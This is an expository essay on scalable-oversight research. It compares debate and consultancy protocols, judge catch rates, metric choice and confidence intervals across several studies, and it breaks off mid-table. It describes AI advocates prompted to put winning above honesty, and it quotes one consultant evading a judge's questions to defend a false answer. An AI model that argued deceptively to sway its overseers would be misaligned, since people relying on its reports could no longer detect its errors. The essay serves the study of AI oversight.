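Michael's reply that he never meant the 50/50 design for practical use also answers many of these objections. In crash tests, engineers likewise drive every car into a wall, though few cars on the road ever hit one, because they want to compare the cars, not predict the number of accidents.

Roger partly agreed. He thought ordinary consultancy makes sense as a "debugging baseline" for researchers who want to find out how to make debate work, but that those who want to know how best to use an expert they don't trust should compare debate with the best available alternative. Michael expected the open comparison to become more interesting and realistic once training began, and could imagine consultancy closing much of the gap with debate.

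Even Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, who dislike assigned consultancy as a baseline, object that results from open consultancy depend heavily on how today's models behave, and that future models may behave differently. A model that is honest on nearly every question today reveals little about how a judge would fare if a later one were not. Assigning the wrong answer lets researchers study that case now. However, the results hold only if current models can simulate dishonesty "reasonably well", as Sudhir and colleagues say of both their own benchmark and the earlier debate experiments.

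The defence is convincing on how often the advocate is wrong. One half is an arbitrary figure, but it gives r and w equal weight, and anyone who has both rates can calculate the score for another value of p, as long as judges don't become more trusting when the advocate is more accurate. The defence is less convincing on what the advocate says when it is wrong. The test is only as good as the arguments for the wrong answer, and reweighting r and w can't correct for weak ones. Some early experiments had this problem, such as those in 2023 where GPT-4's lies were unconvincing.

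## What happened when a strong model's own answer decided its side?

A coin toss fixes how often the advocate is wrong, but it can't show how judges handle the mistakes a strong model makes by itself. To study those, researchers have to ask the model for its answer and let that answer decide its side. Kenton and colleagues were the first to do this for debate and consultancy together. (Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiment was close to open consultancy but included no debates.)

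Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, played every advocate. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Gemma 7B was the weakest judge, and GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro were about equally good. Gemini 1.5 Pro was as able as the advocates, so its results as a judge are mainly useful for comparison. Each of the nine tasks supplied 128 questions with two candidate answers, for a total of 1,152 questions.

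### The questions

On three "extractive" tasks, the advocates could read an article that the judge could not. One task used the science fiction stories from the earlier debate experiments, and another used yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. The third used GPQA, a set of very hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics, with an expert's explanation of the right answer as the article. Advocates could quote from the article, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly.

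Five "closed" tasks had no article, so the judge and the advocates had the same information and differed only in ability. These were GPQA without the explanations, the MMLU exam questions, an arithmetic task, a logic task and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The ninth task, MMMU, had college-level questions with images. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could process images, so it was the only judge on that task, and the MMMU results provide no evidence about weak judges.

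Most tasks came with wrong answers to draw from, but the experimenters had to construct them for the arithmetic and logic tasks.

In the arithmetic task, GSM8KQA, the judge chose between two short programs, one of which gave the right number. In one problem, Joy can read 8 pages in 20 minutes, and the task is to find how many hours she needs to read 120 pages. The answer is 5, because 120 pages take 300 minutes. A wrong program might return 300 without converting minutes to hours. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote both programs, so the wrong option was a mistake a real model had made, though that model was weaker than the advocate. When Gemini 1.0 Pro was also the judge, it chose between two of its own programs.

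PrOntoQA, the logic task, uses artificial puzzles. Each one contains facts, such as "Fae is a cat", general rules, and a conclusion to judge true or false, such as "Fae is not herbivorous". Each puzzle also comes with a correct chain of reasoning, and the experimenters made the wrong option by flipping the statements in that chain, changing "is" to "is not" and vice versa. For example, if the rules make every cat a carnivore, the wrong chain states that Fae is not a carnivore. A careful judge could catch this by checking each step against the given rules, without knowing anything about cats.

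The open advocates chose between two answers that someone else had prepared, so "the model's own mistake" here means that Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the wrong one. If it had been free to write its own answer to Joy's problem, it might have made a different error or none at all.

### Sorting the transcripts

Kenton and colleagues got open-role results by sorting their assigned-role transcripts according to the answer Gemini 1.5 Pro gave when asked directly. On the extractive tasks, it could see the article when it answered. They had run two consultancies for each question, one for each answer, so one always matched Gemini's choice.

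No consultant knew that its side matched its own answer. Every consultant received instructions that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty", and that it should consider how important it was not to concede. So even a consultant that agreed with its assigned answer worked from a prompt written for one that might have to lie. The experiment shows what happens when a model argues for an answer it would have given, which may differ from what happens when a model sincerely explains its answer.

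Sorting changed the set of consultancies but left the set of debates the same, so open debate has the same judge accuracy as assigned debate by construction, apart from rare cases in which the judge gave an invalid answer. In the forum discussion, Roger said that open debate seemed roughly as bad as regular debate and that it was still unclear to him what it was supposed to add. It adds nothing to the procedure here, but it records which side the model would have taken, so researchers can look separately at the debates in which the model would have been wrong.

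The judge of a debate did not have that record. It saw two debaters, Alice and Bob, and could not tell which was the protagonist, so it could not defer to the protagonist. A consultancy judge could always defer, because there was only one advocate. This difference alone would tend to raise the acceptance rate and lower the catch rate in consultancy, whatever the quality of the arguments.

### How many errors there were to catch

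Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the correct answer on 88% of extractive questions, 84% of closed questions and 71% of multimodal questions. With 128 questions per task, these figures imply roughly how many times the advocate was wrong:

| Tasks | Questions | Score for always deferring | Questions with a wrong advocate | Margin of error on the catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive (three) | 384 | 88% | about 46 | ±14 points |
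| Closed (five) | 640 | 84% | about 102 | ±10 points |
| Multimodal (one) | 128 | 71% | about 37 | ±16 points |

The margins are 95% intervals for a catch rate near one half. They would be somewhat narrower for a rate close to zero.

The experiment made about five million calls to language models, but only about 185 of its questions tested whether a judge could catch the advocate's own mistake. Using four judges did not increase that number, because they all judged the same questions. In most cases the experimenters also had a question judged twice, with the answers in a different order. This did not increase the number either, and they sensibly averaged each pair of judgments before calculating their error bars.

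Single tasks had even fewer wrong advocates, on average about 15 for an extractive task and about 20 for a closed one, so the margin of error is more than 20 points either way. Tasks that were easy for Gemini 1.5 Pro must have had fewer. Kenton and colleagues published separate charts for all nine tasks, but only very large differences in them deserve much weight.

### What the judges did

The published charts and their written description show a clear pattern for right and wrong advocates, although the text gives no exact values for r and w.

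On every task, judges sided with the advocate that chose its own side at least as often in open consultancy as in open debate. As a result, they did slightly better in consultancy than in debate when that advocate was right, but "much worse" when it was wrong. Judges in debate were also less accurate when that advocate was wrong, but the difference was smaller.

This advantage of debate did not show up in overall accuracy. On the extractive tasks, judges were more accurate in open consultancy than in open debate. The strongest judge did about equally well in both on the closed and multimodal tasks, while the weaker judges did better in consultancy on the closed tasks.

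Some invented rates show how these findings fit together. Suppose that on the 640 closed questions a judge accepts 95% of right answers in consultancy and 88% in debate, but catches 15% of wrong answers in consultancy and 50% in debate.

| Invented example, 640 closed questions | Open consultancy | Open debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 538) | 511 | 473 |
| Wrong answers rejected (of 102) | 15 | 51 |
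| Judge sides with the advocate | 93% | 82% |
| Judge accuracy | 82% | 82% |

The debate judge catches more than three times as many errors but also rejects 38 more right answers, so the two scores are the same. At this advocate accuracy, each point lost on the acceptance rate cancels about five points gained on the catch rate. On the extractive tasks, where the advocate was right more often, it cancels about seven. A protocol with a slightly lower acceptance rate and a much higher catch rate can therefore easily be less accurate overall.

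Kenton and colleagues thought the catch rate was probably the more important result, because training on the judge's verdicts would reward every wrong answer that the judge accepted. In the invented example, consultancy would reward 87 of the 102 wrong answers and debate would reward 51. But debate would withhold the reward from 65 right answers, compared with 27 in consultancy. The experiment involved no training, and nobody has measured which kind of error does more damage in training. I expect consistently rewarding a systematic mistake to be worse than withholding rewards from scattered right answers.

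The paper's introduction makes a stronger claim, that judges in open consultancy are "equally convinced" whether the consultant has chosen the right answer or not. Taken literally, this means the judge cannot tell right consultants from wrong ones. The judge's accuracy could then approach the consultant's only if the judge accepted almost every answer. On the closed tasks, a judge who accepted 90% of answers, right or wrong, would score 77%, and one who accepted 99% would score 83%. Both the claim and the accuracy figures are approximate, so the judges probably had some ability to discriminate, though it can't have been much.

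### Why debate judges still missed errors

Judges made many mistakes even when they heard both sides. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that the strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had got wrong (12 from the logic task and 12 from TruthfulQA).

On the logic task, 11 of the 12 failures came from the judge's errors in logic. The debater with the right answer had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge didn't make use of this. Better arguments would have helped little in those cases, because the transcript already contained the necessary information. In the remaining failure, the honest side debated poorly.

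The TruthfulQA failures were more varied. In six of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater won by adopting a reading that suited its answer. In two more, the honest debater argued weakly, and in another two, the dishonest debater got the judge to focus on only part of the question. The judge made a logical error in one, and another could not be decided without outside information. The six ambiguous cases are arguably faults in the questions, so counting them as failures overstates how often the judge was fooled.

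Cutting the exchange from three rounds to one had no significant effect on accuracy in either protocol. Letting the judge reason step by step before its verdict either had no significant effect or lowered accuracy. The experimenters suspected that weak judges who reasoned for themselves paid less attention to the stronger model's arguments. They tested both remedies with assigned roles and measured overall accuracy, so they could have missed an improvement limited to cases where the advocate itself was mistaken.

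### The correction

The results above are the corrected ones. Kenton and colleagues announced the experiment in a forum post on 8 July 2024, and an error in the original open consultancy charts was discovered in the discussion below the post.

Roger compared the open-role chart with the chart of how well each model did alone. On the closed tasks, weak judges in open consultancy seemed to score about as well as they did without help. This surprised him, because they could have scored higher by simply trusting the consultant, a stronger model arguing for its own answer. He thought the judges were suspicious because they couldn't know the consultant was honest, and that their suspicion cancelled many of the benefits of open consultancy.

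His reading of the chart was reasonable, but his comment led Kenton and colleagues to check their code and find a bug. The code had used the weak judge's direct answer, instead of the consultant's own, to pick the consultant's side, so consultants in the faulty chart argued for whatever the judge already believed.

Suppose a weak judge alone answers 65% of the closed questions correctly. With the bug, the consultant always argues for the judge's answer, so a judge who always agrees scores 65%. Without the bug, the consultant argues for Gemini 1.5 Pro's answer, and a judge who always agrees scores 84%. Fixing the bug did raise weak judges' accuracy in open consultancy to roughly the consultant's own, higher than in open debate. It also made judges side with the protagonist slightly more often in debate, but debate accuracy stayed the same because relabelling a debater does not change the verdict.

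The bug and its repair accidentally provide one of the clearest demonstrations of the ceiling effect. The repair left every argument and verdict the same and changed only which consultancies counted, yet accuracy moved from the judge's own level to the consultant's. Both scores were close to the accuracy of the model that had picked the sides.

The corrected result also weakens Roger's suspicion hypothesis. A weak judge must have disagreed with Gemini 1.5 Pro on many questions before hearing any arguments. If the judge had kept its own answer on most of them, its accuracy could not have risen to the consultant's level. The judges apparently deferred to the consultant, although they had been told that it might be arguing for the incorrect answer. Recchia and colleagues found that people, by contrast, rejected enough right answers to score lower than they would have by always deferring.

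Weak judges in open consultancy already trust the consultant, so Roger's complaint that they would do better to trust it no longer applies there. It does apply to open debate, because on the closed tasks a weak judge who knew which debater was the protagonist could have raised its accuracy by always agreeing with that debater, though it would then have caught none of the protagonist's errors.

Kenton and colleagues replaced the charts in the forum post, but the paper's wording differs between versions. A revised preprint gives a single rate of correct choices for each group of tasks (88%, 84% and 71%), as it should if Gemini 1.5 Pro's own answers decide the sides. It still describes judges as roughly equally accurate in the two open protocols on closed and multimodal tasks. The version published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, limits this claim to the strongest judge and adds that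 weaker judges did worse in debate. The NeurIPS version is the one to cite, since the preprint's wording makes open debate look better on accuracy than it was.

### Were the model's own mistakes harder to catch?

Kenton and colleagues compared open consultants with assigned ones and found that judges did about equally well with both when the consultant was right. When the consultant was wrong, judges did worse if it had chosen the wrong answer itself than if it had been assigned that answer.

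One published transcript shows that an assigned error can be easy to catch. The question was how long ago an AI first beat a professional at Go, and the consultant had to argue for 1996, although the correct answer was 2016. The judge asked for the names of the program and the player. The consultant replied that these details "might require delving into less accessible archives", then named a program, Handtalk, but no opponent. When the judge pressed again, the consultant blamed the passage of time. The judge noticed the evasion and chose 2016.

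Gemini 1.5 Pro mentioned AlphaGo's 2016 victory in its opening argument, so it would presumably have answered 2016 if asked directly. In that case, the sorting would have removed this transcript from open consultancy. The remaining consultancies for wrong answers were on questions where Gemini 1.5 Pro itself chose the wrong answer, and it may well have had more arguments for that answer.

The true difference between the two kinds of error is larger than the published comparison suggests. Every question had only one wrong option, so the assigned consultancies for wrong answers include all the open ones. The catch rate for assigned consultants is therefore an average:

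assigned catch rate = p·(catch rate on errors the model would not have made) + (1 − p)·w

Suppose that on the multimodal task, where p is 0.71, judges caught 50% of all assigned errors and 30% of those the model would have made itself. They must then have caught 58% of the errors it would not have made. The gap between these two kinds of error is 28 points, while comparing the model's own errors with all assigned errors gives only 20. On the other tasks, the model's own errors make up a smaller share of the assigned ones, so the published gap is closer to the true one.

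The same overlap makes the similar results for right consultants less informative than they look. On the closed tasks, 84% of the assigned consultancies for right answers also count as open consultancies. If judges accepted 90% of those and only 70% of the rest, the assigned acceptance rate would be 87%, only three points below the open rate. So judges may have been much less willing to accept right answers on questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro got wrong, even though the open and assigned rates are similar.

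Kenton and colleagues suspect that the model's own mistakes were harder to catch because they occurred on harder questions. That seems likely to be a large part of the explanation. The closed group ranges from grade-school arithmetic to graduate-level science, so its 102 or so wrong advocates probably came disproportionately from the science. The debates point in the same direction. Judges were less accurate when the protagonist was wrong even though they didn't know who the protagonist was, so deference can't explain the drop. (Difficulty also complicates any comparison between right and wrong advocates, whatever the protocol.)

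But there are other possible causes. A model may argue better for an answer it would have given itself. That could also explain the drop in debate accuracy, since the wrong side would then have the stronger case. The judge may also share the advocate's misconception, which is different from finding the question difficult. A judge who has no idea about a two-option question will guess right half the time, while one who shares the misconception will usually be wrong even before the consultant speaks.

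Researchers could begin to separate these causes by scoring each judge's unaided answers on the questions Gemini 1.5 Pro got wrong. Suppose a judge gets 15% of them right after a consultancy. If it would have got 50% right alone, the consultant has persuaded it to abandon many correct answers. If it would also have got 15% right alone, it probably made the same mistakes as Gemini, and a consultant that agreed with it was unlikely to correct them.

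## How should judge accuracy be reported when the advocate is rarely wrong?

Kenton and colleagues' charts separate right advocates from wrong ones, but anyone who wants r and w has to read them off by eye. Four counts would have been enough, because every verdict in an open protocol belongs in one cell of this table:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advocate right | Correct acceptance | False rejection |
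| Advocate wrong | False acceptance | Correct rejection (a catch) |

A false acceptance is a wrong answer that the judge accepts, which happens at a rate of 1 − w. A false rejection is a right answer that the judge rejects, which happens at a rate of 1 − r. These names are less ambiguous than "sensitivity" and "false positive", whose meaning depends on which kind of answer counts as positive. In the medical comparison above, a wrong answer corresponded to the disease, so w was the sensitivity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) counts correct answers as positive, so its sensitivity is r.

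A report should give the share of questions on which the advocate was right (p), the rate at which the judge accepted right answers (r), the rate at which the judge rejected wrong ones (w), and the number of questions on which the advocate was wrong. Readers need r to interpret w, because a judge who rejects everything has w = 1 and r = 0. They need p to calculate accuracy from the two rates, and the number of wrong answers to assess how reliable the estimate of w is.

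Readers also need to know how unusable verdicts were counted. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models check AI-written feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, and about 9.7% of the checks came back without a usable label. Counting those checks as rejections would raise the share of bad feedback caught, even though the models gave no usable judgment on them.

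In the same experiment, experts labelled the feedback that six of the models had written and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most checkers accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A checker that accepted exactly 96% and rejected exactly 25% would be 90.7% accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted the least valid feedback, 83.8%, which gives an accuracy of about 81.5%. Nobody argued for the feedback, so this was checking and not consultancy, but in both settings a judge can be highly accurate while missing most of the errors.

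### Two invented judges

Suppose a consultancy judge accepts 95% of right answers and rejects 20% of wrong ones, while a debate judge accepts 88% and rejects 55%. Both judge the same 5,000 questions, and the advocate is right on 98% of them.

| Invented example, p = 0.98 | Consultancy judge | Debate judge |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 4,900) | 4,655 | 4,312 |
| Right answers rejected | 245 | 588 |
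| Wrong answers accepted (of 100) | 80 | 45 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 20 | 55 |

Three common scores give different impressions of these judges. The next table also shows what happens if p falls to 0.50 while r and w stay the same.

| Score | Consultancy, p = 0.98 | Debate, p = 0.98 | Consultancy, p = 0.50 | Debate, p = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.5% | 87.3% | 57.5% | 71.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 57.5% | 71.5% | 57.5% | 71.5% |
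| Macro-F1 | 0.538 | 0.540 | 0.505 | 0.707 |

Judge accuracy is six points higher with consultancy on the easy questions and 14 points higher with debate on the hard ones, so the order must reverse at some intermediate difficulty.

Balanced accuracy is (r + w)/2, so changing p does not affect it if r and w stay the same. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) gives an intuitive interpretation of this metric, which it calls macro recall. Applied here, balanced accuracy is the chance that the judge is correct on a case drawn by tossing a coin to choose between "advocate right" and "advocate wrong", then picking a random case of that kind. A 50/50 consultancy measures this score directly, except that here the advocate chose the wrong answers itself.

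### Why macro-F1 still depends on p

Macro-F1 averages two F1 scores, one for the class "answer correct" and one for "answer incorrect". Each has the same form:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false acceptances + false rejections)

For "answer correct", the hits are the right answers the judge accepts, and the debate judge's score at p = 0.98 is 8,624/9,257, or 0.932. For "answer incorrect", the hits are the wrong answers the judge rejects, and the debate judge's score is only 110/743, or 0.148, which brings its average to 0.540. The consultancy judge's two scores are 0.966 and 0.110, which average 0.538.

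The debate judge catches nearly three times as many errors as the consultancy judge, yet their macro-F1 scores are almost equal because false rejections dominate the "answer incorrect" part of the score. Most answers are right, so only 55 of the debate judge's 643 rejections (8.6%) fall on wrong answers, much the same share as the consultancy judge's 20 of 265 (7.5%). At p = 0.50 the shares are 82% and 80%, and macro-F1 reflects the difference in catch rates. At p = 0.99 the consultancy judge has the higher macro-F1, 0.518 to 0.508, although neither judge has changed.

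Macro-F1 is still better than accuracy when judges tend to agree with everything, which is why Elasky and colleagues use it. But readers can't compare macro-F1 scores from two experiments unless they know p in both.

Readers also need to know which macro-F1 a paper reports. Opitz points out that researchers use the same name for a different calculation, which averages precision and recall over the classes and then combines the two averages. On the invented judges at p = 0.98, that version gives 0.551 for consultancy and 0.614 for debate, a clear win for debate where the first version gave a near tie from the same eight counts.

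The choice of score can change which judge a developer picks. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 model responses, of which 8.3% broke a safety rule. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses, while Judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%. B scores higher on accuracy and macro-F1, but A scores higher on balanced accuracy. Collot and colleagues call A the correct choice, which is fair if the two rates matter equally. But A raised 64 more false alarms than B while catching 16 more violations, and a team that has to investigate every alarm might prefer B.

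### What balanced accuracy is good for

Giving r and w equal weight may look arbitrary, but Collot and colleagues have an argument for it. They want a judge whose verdicts show which of two models is better. If an advocate's accuracy rises by some amount, the share of its answers that the judge accepts rises by that amount multiplied by

J = r + w − 1

Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, is the rate at which a judge accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts incorrect ones. Balanced accuracy is J rescaled to (J + 1)/2. The consultancy judge has a J of 0.15 and the debate judge 0.43. If one advocate is right on 80% of questions and another on 90%, the consultancy judge accepts 92.0% of the weaker advocate's answers and 93.5% of the stronger one's, a gap of 1.5 points. The debate judge accepts 79.4% and 83.7%, a gap of 4.3 points. If training rewarded acceptance, the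 better advocate's advantage would be nearly three times as large under debate as under consultancy.

Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 cases in which a developer chose among three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy identified the best judge 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1 and 67.5% for accuracy. The simulation drew the judges' error rates uniformly between 0 and 1, so about half of the judges were worse than chance. Real judges are more alike, so the advantage of balanced accuracy may differ in size for them.

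Lee and colleagues put the same quantity to another use. A developer who knows a judge's r and w can estimate how often an advocate is right on questions that have no answer key:

estimated p = (share of answers accepted + w − 1) / (r + w − 1)

The consultancy judge in the example accepts 94.7% of all answers, and (0.947 + 0.20 − 1)/0.15 recovers the advocate's accuracy of 0.98. But dividing by 0.15 multiplies any error in the accepted share by almost seven, compared with a little over two for the debate judge. A judge who always defers provides no information about the advocate, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The method works only if r and w are the same on questions with and without an answer key.

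No single score can replace the four counts. A judge with r = 0.55 and w = 0.88 has the same balanced accuracy as the debate judge, 71.5%, but would reject 2,205 of the 4,900 right answers to catch 88 wrong ones. Collot and colleagues recommend looking at the full table alongside the score, and warn that balanced accuracy is stable only if the judge's error rates are stable. Those rates may well change with p, since a more accurate advocate's remaining errors probably fall on harder questions.

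### How many wrong advocates are enough?

With 128 questions, the number Kenton and colleagues used per task, an advocate that chooses the correct side with probability p = 0.98 will be wrong on two or three questions on average. About one time in 13, it will be wrong on none, and the experiment can't show whether the judge catches the advocate's errors.

Suppose the advocate is wrong on three questions and the judge catches one of the errors. The estimate of w, the share of the advocate's errors that the judge catches, is then 33%. The textbook 95% interval, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT) to assume that the estimate follows a bell curve, runs from −20% to 87%. If the judge catches none, the same formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies certainty that the judge never catches an error. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025)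 shows that this interval is also too narrow in less extreme cases. In its simulations with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, and the Wilson interval is easy to calculate. If the judge catches k of n wrong answers, the 95% interval is

(k + 1.92)/(n + 3.84) ± 1.96 × √(k(n − k)/n + 0.96)/(n + 3.84)

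The centre of the Wilson interval is the catch rate the judge would have with about two more catches and two more misses, which pulls the estimate away from 0% and 100% when the sample is small. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), the Wilson interval and the Bayesian Jeffreys interval did best on simulated yes-or-no results.

| Wrong answers caught | Estimate of w | Wilson 95% interval |
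|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0% | 0% to 56% |
| 1 of 3 | 33% | 6% to 79% |
| 20 of 100 | 20% | 13% to 29% |
| 55 of 100 | 55% | 45% to 64% |

The interval for one catch in three includes the catch rates of both invented judges. With 100 wrong advocates, their intervals are well apart.

To estimate w to within ten points, an experiment needs about 93 wrong advocates if the true rate is near 50%, and about 60 if it is near 20%. Finding 93 takes 186 questions on average when p is 0.50, 930 when p is 0.90, and 4,650 when p is 0.98. Fewer wrong advocates are enough to tell which of two protocols has the higher catch rate if the gap is large. If the rates are 20% and 55%, about 29 wrong advocates per protocol give an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference. Finding 29 still takes about 1,450 questions when p is 0.98.

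The judge does not need to hear all of these cases. The experimenters can easily collect the advocate's answer to every question, and they know which answers are right. They could therefore run the full protocol on every question the advocate gets wrong and a random sample of the rest, then use the p from the full set to calculate accuracy. With 93 questions of each kind, the judge would hear 186 cases instead of 4,650. However, the judge must not learn that the advocate is wrong in half of them, because that could change both rates.

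Balanced accuracy is still imprecise when the advocate makes few errors. If the advocate is wrong on three of 128 questions and the judge catches one more of those errors, the catch rate w rises by 33 points and balanced accuracy by 17, but accuracy rises by less than one. Accuracy looks much steadier, mainly because it hardly depends on w.

### Ten transcripts of one question

Running the protocol several times on each question does not make up for having few questions on which the advocate is wrong. Suppose the advocate is wrong on three questions, each with ten transcripts, and the judge catches the error in all ten transcripts of one question and in none of the other 20. Treating the 30 verdicts as separate cases gives a catch rate of 33% with an interval from 19% to 51%. That interval is too narrow, because the judge has only shown that it can catch one mistake out of three, and the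 interval for one catch in three is 6% to 79%.

Transcripts on the same question are not independent, because they share a tempting wrong answer and a gap in the judge's knowledge. The usual formula for the effective number of cases is the number of verdicts divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of transcripts per question and ρ is the correlation between verdicts on the same question. With three questions and ten transcripts each, the 30 verdicts are equivalent to between five and six independent ones if ρ is 0.5, and to three if ρ is 1. Repeated transcripts help measure how reliably a judge catches a particular mistake, but they can't show how it would handle others. Verdicts on several questions about one article are also partly dependent.

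The standard statistical corrections for grouped data give error bars that are too small when there are few groups, according to *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026). Bowyer and colleagues also found that the usual adjustment failed on small sets of grouped questions, and that only a Bayesian model with the groups built in gave intervals of the right size. For w, each question with a wrong advocate is a group, so a report should count those questions, not the transcripts.

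### A flat average that hid two movements

Even when half the advocates in an experiment argue for the wrong side, the results can hide what happened to the judges. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten technologies such as nuclear fusion and 3D-printed organs. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in debate, and in consultancy it argued for each statement in separate runs. The experimenters assigned the sides, as in the earlier 50/50 experiments.

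The experimenters grouped judges by their prior beliefs. "Grounded" judges start with the right general view of a topic, for instance that humans have achieved controlled nuclear fusion, and "erroneous" judges start with the wrong one. About half of the human judges were in each group. For language models, the experimenters wrote the belief into the judge's standing instructions. Each judge chose between two statements before and after hearing the arguments.

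People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. Only the rise was statistically significant. But the two groups started ten points apart and, judging from the percentages, probably had only about 92 and 80 members, so chance could easily explain the nine-point gap between their final scores.

The averages for Claude Sonnet 4, an older and weaker model that acted as judge, barely moved. Splitting them by prior belief changes the picture:

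| Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, all | 52.3% | 50.8% |
| Debate, grounded | 91.4% | 93.4% |
| Debate, erroneous | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| Consultancy, all | 51.5% | 48.0% |
| Consultancy, grounded | 92% | 75% |
| Consultancy, erroneous | 11% | 21% |

Debate slightly strengthened whatever the judge already believed, and consultancy weakened it. The net change under debate was only about four verdicts in one group and ten in the other, out of roughly 198 each. Those 198 include two versions of most debates, with the arguments in a different order, so they provide less evidence than 198 separate debates would. The effect of debate was larger for GPT-5.2. Its average accuracy rose only from 51.5% to 52.5%, but accuracy among its erroneous judges fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. Since the two groups were about the same size, accuracy among its grounded judges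 must have risen from about 86% to 99%.

The pattern did not hold for every model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, debate helped both groups, and the erroneous judges went from 3.5% to 20.2%. Carro and colleagues also acknowledge a problem with their method. They told the judge to answer from the assigned point of view but to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so a judge that kept its false belief may just have been following the first half of the instruction.

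Carro and colleagues group the results by what the judge believed at the start, whereas r and w depend on whether the advocate was right, so none of these percentages is an acceptance rate or a catch rate. The difference matters in consultancy, where half the consultants argued for the true statement and half for the false one. Suppose a judge can't tell good arguments from bad and gives in to a fixed share of the consultants who disagree with it. Grounded judges would then lose accuracy because some consultants were wrong, and erroneous judges would gain accuracy because some were right, which is what happened. So the rise from 11% to 21% does not show that the judge had learned to recognise the truth. Testing that would require splitting each group again by the consultant's side, as Rahman and colleagues did in their COVID-19 study.

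Even that split would show how judges handle falsehoods the advocate was assigned, not the advocate's own mistakes. To test how judges handle those mistakes, the experimenters would also need to ask Claude Opus 4.5 which statement in each pair it believes, and they do not report how often it would have been right. If it knew the answer to 98 of the 100 pairs, only the other two could test whether a judge catches the advocate's mistakes, however many of the study's more than 75,000 language-model verdicts concerned them.

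## Can judges reject wrong answers on problems that strong models often fail?

Elasky and colleagues avoided the shortage of wrong advocates by choosing problems that strong models often fail. Working alone, their strong models solved between 60% and 74% of the problems. One pair of models produced about 257 wrong answers, more than the roughly 185 in all nine tasks of the 2024 experiment with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models also reached these wrong answers themselves rather than being assigned them.

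### A failed first attempt

Three months earlier, two of the same researchers had reached almost the opposite conclusion. *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight* (Elasky and Nakasako, 2026), a February post on the forum LessWrong, compared debate with consultancy in 16 conditions, using GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B as debaters and smaller models from the same families as judges. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 conditions, tied in four and did better in one. In nearly every condition, judges did at least as well when they saw the answers without any arguments.

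The worst results came when two debaters each wrote a program for the same task and then argued. With GPT-5-mini, the judge accepted 90% of wrong programs after a debate, 39% after two separate consultancies and 30% after seeing only the programs. Elasky and Nakasako thought that a judge who hears two confident debaters answer each other concludes that one must be right. By May, Elasky and colleagues blamed faulty tasks and tests in the benchmark, BigCodeBench. Both explanations could be partly true.

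An automated review flagged problems in 646 of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks. One task asked for a series of values over a range of dates, including both end dates. For 1 to 10 January that makes ten values, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge accepted them, but the answer key counted both as wrong.

Mistakes in the answer key distort a catch rate much more than they do accuracy. Suppose an advocate gets 20 of 1,000 problems wrong, and the key is wrong on another 20 that it answers correctly. Half of the advocate's 40 apparent errors are then correct answers that a good judge should accept.

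The researchers rejected BigCodeBench and two other benchmarks for unreliable labels, and four more because their models had already solved nearly everything in them. These were sensible reasons, but the May experiment ended up differing from the February one in models, benchmarks, formats and prompts, so it is hard to say which change made the difference. A positive result that follows a largely negative one also needs more confirmation than one from a first attempt.

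### What the judge saw

The main experiment used 976 programming-contest problems from the CodeContests+ collection and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A program for a contest problem was correct if it passed a set of hidden tests. Each puzzle shows several pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must apply the rule to a new grid, and a single wrong square makes the answer wrong.

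The proposer wrote an answer, and the judge had to label it correct or incorrect. Elasky and colleagues varied what else the judge read:

- **Answer only:** the problem and the proposer's answer.
- **Open consultancy:** the answer and two speeches by the proposer in its defence.
- **One critique:** the answer and a critic's assessment, in which a second copy of the strong model agrees or disagrees and gives its reasons.
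- **Full debate:** the answer, the critic's assessment and two rounds of speeches by both sides.

The judge could always see the whole problem, unlike in the reading experiments where only the debaters had the article. In almost all the comparisons, the proposer's answer was also the same in every version, so only the extra text could change the verdict. (Some of the Gemini runs used newly written answers.)

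The main score was macro-F1, which penalizes blind agreement much more than accuracy does. A judge that accepted every answer from Claude Opus 4.6 would be right on about 60% of the puzzles, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.38.

### Results for the five pairs

The judge was always a weaker model from the same family as the proposer. In the names of the Qwen models (from Alibaba) and the gpt-oss models (from OpenAI), the number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters.

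| Strong model and judge | Problems | Solved alone (strong model, judge) | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, debate | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
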